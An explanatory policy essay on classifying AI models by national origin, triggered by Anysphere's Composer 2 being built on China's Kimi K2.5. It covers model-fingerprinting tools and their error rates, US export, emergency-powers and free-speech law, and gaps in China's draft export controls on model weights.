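Anysphere, which makes Cursor, released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It said it had built the model by further training a base model, but did not name the base. Within hours, an independent developer examining Cursor's API traffic found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to a letter to Anysphere from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Anysphere then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor had more than a million daily users at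 the time, and more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. Those companies could have been using Chinese weights without downloading a Chinese model themselves.

A leftover label gave Composer 2 away, and a more careful company would have changed it.

Anysphere extensively trained Kimi further, starting from weights that Moonshot had already trained. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere's engineers first trained the model on a large collection of data, most of it code. They used most of the computing for this stage on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could handle more of a program at once. After a short round of training on specific coding tasks, they used reinforcement learning to make it better at working as an agent.

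### When does a Chinese model stop being Chinese?

Composer 2 is American if models are classified by their publisher's nationality, and Chinese if they are classified by the origin of their starting weights. Classifying it by how much computing each company contributed could give either answer, depending on how long Anysphere trained the model. Other models are even harder to classify.

| Model | Publisher | Where its weights began | Trained on a Chinese model's answers? |
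|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Anysphere (American) | Moonshot | Not known |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | Nvidia (American) | Alibaba, then DeepSeek | Yes, at DeepSeek |
| Nvidia's own Nemotron models | Nvidia (American) | Nvidia | Possibly |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek (Chinese) | Meta | Yes |

The Nvidia examples come from *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American technology company Cisco and the firm VAIL. Of the 46 models in Nvidia's Nemotron family that VAIL had catalogued, 27 began as Alibaba's Qwen. Most are small research models, but a strict ban on Chinese derivatives would still cover more than half of the catalogued models in this American family.

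Nvidia has also used Qwen to write training data for some models. Under Cisco's definition, a model descends from another if its developer inherited the other model's weights or formally distilled it, but not if the developer only trained on text that the other model wrote. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill also counts distillation, which most developers now do by training on another model's text. The Pentagon might therefore treat a model that Nvidia built from scratch as a derivative of Qwen, depending on how officials read "substantially derived".

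Whether a model counts as Chinese or American should depend on the risk. If officials fear a hidden flaw, no fixed amount of retraining makes Composer 2 safe, because planted behaviour can survive retraining. If they fear that Beijing will cut off supplies, Composer 2 is already American for that purpose, since Moonshot can't take it back. Sanctions on a developer depend instead on who owns the company and where it is based. Chang and colleagues similarly argue against giving each model a single country of origin, though they don't recommend any particular restriction.

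### Can outsiders identify a model's ancestor?

An inspector who has both models' weights can compare them directly. In April, Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, which checks the models' design, how they divide text into tokens, and the weights themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

Cisco's toolkit correctly judged whether two models were related in 96.4% of 111 pairs, according to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*. All four errors were related pairs that it missed after extreme distillation or major changes to a model's structure. The published scores imply that it recognised 52 of 56 related pairs and wrongly linked none of the other 55.

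That is a good result, but 55 unrelated pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. An inspector would normally compare a suspect model with many possible ancestors, and the kit came with fingerprints of about 150. Suppose that each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, independently of the others:

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

A model with no Chinese ancestry would then have a 78% chance of matching at least one of the 150. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing methods for lacking firm statistical guarantees, which limits their reliability when the stakes are high. A company that could lose a Pentagon contract over a match would make the same complaint.

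Inspectors often won't have a suspect model's weights, because it runs on its owner's servers, but they can compare its predictions with those of possible base models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested this on five models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's answers. The true base was always among the top two candidates, but its average rank was 1.8, so it came first only once.

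The method of Wu and colleagues also does not reliably distinguish shared ancestry from shared training data. Two models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models with a common base scored 0.39. After a correction for vocabulary, the scores were 0.35 and 0.33, so the separately trained models still scored higher. Heavy compression also makes a model harder to match to its original. Heavily compressed models scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for similarity to their originals, barely above the 0.81 for the closest pair of different models.

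Chang and colleagues used a looser test. For each Nemotron model, they found the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue and counted how many were Qwen. The average share of Qwen models was 28% for Nemotron models that began as Qwen, 20% for those Nvidia had built itself and 4% for those based on Meta's Llama. These averages are in the expected order, but the share for individual models ranged from 0 to 54% in the Qwen-based group and from 1 to 38% in Nvidia's own, so a score of 25% could easily come from either group.

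*Stemma* (2026) describes a method for telling whether models are related using only their answers. The method sorts the answers into a limited set of choices, so that changes in wording matter less, and it separated related from unrelated models better than earlier methods. An inspector could try something like this on Cursor without Anysphere's help.

Fingerprinting tools can help a government decide which companies to investigate, but they are too weak to prove a violation by themselves. A company hiding a model's origin could deliberately make the same changes that fooled Cisco's kit. Training records and engineers' testimony are better evidence. A government that wants to enforce an origin rule should require companies to keep those records and use fingerprints to identify companies that may be lying.

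### Export rules and published weights

American export rules exclude most technology and software that is "published", meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on freely. The definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*, covers subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and similar channels. The short-lived 2025 rule on model weights contained the same exemption. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. That is probably true of models with permissive licences, but less certain when a licence restricts who may redistribute the weights.

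BIS can reasonably reply that it wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. It already controls some files for 3D-printing guns even after someone has posted them online. It could make a similar exception for the weights of models whose hacking ability passes a threshold.

Restricting a model after it is published comes too late to stop its spread. To act earlier, the government would have to make Meta or Nvidia get permission before publishing. Courts might treat that requirement as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow prior restraints.

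The export rules are also the wrong tool against Kimi, because an American who downloads it is importing it. Just Security called applying export controls to imports "puzzling" and suggested that a company whose intellectual property had been stolen should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the country. But a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect* (2015) that the commission's power over imported articles doesn't cover digital files sent over the internet.

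### The emergency powers statute

The president could instead declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), as officials suggested in July, and restrict dealings in Chinese models. The Commerce Department's ICTS authority relies on the same statute. But the statute exempts "information or informational materials" in any format and by any means of transmission, and its examples include films, compact discs and news feeds.

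A company that wanted to keep using Qwen would argue that a file of numbers, published for anyone to read and copy, is information. It could cite two 2020 rulings in which federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Both judges thought the ban probably violated this exemption, even though the government said it was only regulating business transactions.

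The government would answer that people watch TikTok's videos, while companies run model weights to do work, as they would any other software. If the exemption covered all software, the department probably could not have banned Kaspersky's antivirus programs under its ICTS authority in 2024. This argument is stronger for a coding model inside a power company than for a chatbot that people use mainly to read about politics.

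The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the statute does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*). The ruling doesn't prevent a ban on models, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit some transactions. But it suggests that the justices would be reluctant to extend the law to free downloads, which hardly involve a transaction. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

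### Are weights speech?

Opponents of controls often cite the 1990s fights over encryption software, which the government treated as a munition. *Banning What Beats Us*, a newsletter essay, says that officials backed down after a federal court ruled that source code is speech, but the legal history is less clear-cut. An appeals court ruled against the export limits in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security could sometimes outweigh that protection.

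Programmers read source code and learn from it, which was central to those rulings. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, and this is the best reason to treat weights as a machine. One Lawfare article argues against a free-speech right to distribute weights. Another argues that large language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. On that view, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more than it must.

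No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The most likely outcome seems to be that it covers research on weights and their publication to some degree, but the government can regulate what the model does. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urges officials to "regulate conduct, not code". A rule against letting any untested model control a power station would fit that advice and raise few free-speech problems.

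Americans also have some right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. The government's best modern precedent is the court's decision in January 2025 to uphold the law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. But the justices relied on the risk that China would collect data on 170 million American users, and a copy of Kimi on an American server collects nothing for China. To defend a ban on weights, the government would need to prove some other danger, such as hidden flaws, for which it has much less public evidence. Its case would be weaker still if it cited the models' political slant, because courts are most suspicious of laws that target a point of view.

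A disclosure rule would be easier to defend, although Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing AI companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment. Courts are more tolerant of short factual notices. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld labels showing which country meat came from, but the following year it rejected a rule that made companies say their products had not been found "conflict free". A notice that Airbnb uses Qwen, made by Alibaba in China, looks more like the meat label, but one calling Qwen a security risk would be harder to defend. Reuters, in a report carried by ChinaTechNews, described the plan as a "name and shame" campaign, which would help a company challenge it.

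### What Beijing can hold back

MOFCOM's draft exempts weights that are already public, so the ministry couldn't recall Moonshot's K3. New open releases would still need a licence, even if an automatic one, and the ministry could refuse to let Moonshot publish K4.

Such a refusal would probably work. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can train a model of that size, and officials know them all. The developers also have offices, staff and investors in China, so few would defy the ministry to give a product away. Either government can therefore control open weights most easily before they are published, and Beijing is not constrained by American free-speech law.

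The draft is weaker when officials rely on companies' own judgement. Exporters must decide for themselves whether they have to register, although the commerce ministry invites them to ask for advice in its question-and-answer text. A developer might honestly conclude that its model is outside the limits and publish it. If officials later disagreed, they could punish the company, but the weights would already be public, and the draft exempts public technology. The announcement does not exclude weights released by mistake or leaked by an employee from that exemption.

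The 2025 American rule had a similar weakness. It excluded closed models that were no more powerful than the best published ones, and companies could make that comparison themselves. The National Law Review suggested that the comparison could be very difficult, but noted that a company could ask BIS for a classification. Beijing would avoid some disputes if it offered similar binding rulings.

The ranking test creates another problem for honest companies, because a model's status can change even if the model itself doesn't. Suppose a developer agrees in March to install a private version of a model that ranks 11th in the world. In April the website that publishes the ranking removes two older models, and the developer's model moves up to ninth. To deliver it in May, the developer now needs a licence for a contract it has already signed. Americans run several of the best-known rankings, so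 a change of method at a website in California could alter what China's export rules cover.

A less honest company could manipulate the test by withholding its model from the rankings until after the export, or by submitting a weaker version under the same name. It could also choose evaluations that its model does badly on, unless the ministry specifies which ones count. Officials could run their own tests to prevent this, but then the threshold would no longer depend on public evaluations.

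Even an accurate ranking describes a model only as it was on the day of export. Foreign companies can improve the models they receive, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could lawfully export a model that ranks 15th, and the draft has no obvious way to stop an American customer from retraining it until it is among the best in the world at writing code.

The draft has another gap because it does not cover hosted access to restricted models. Foreigners could collect a closed Chinese model's answers and use them to train their own models.

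The biggest gap in the draft may be geographical, because it covers technology that leaves China, and Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad. If the finished weights first exist in a data centre in Indonesia, they may never cross the Chinese border. Beijing could still argue that the company exported the training code and its engineers' know-how. It could also require approval because the company is Chinese, but it would then be regulating who made the model as well as where the technology went.
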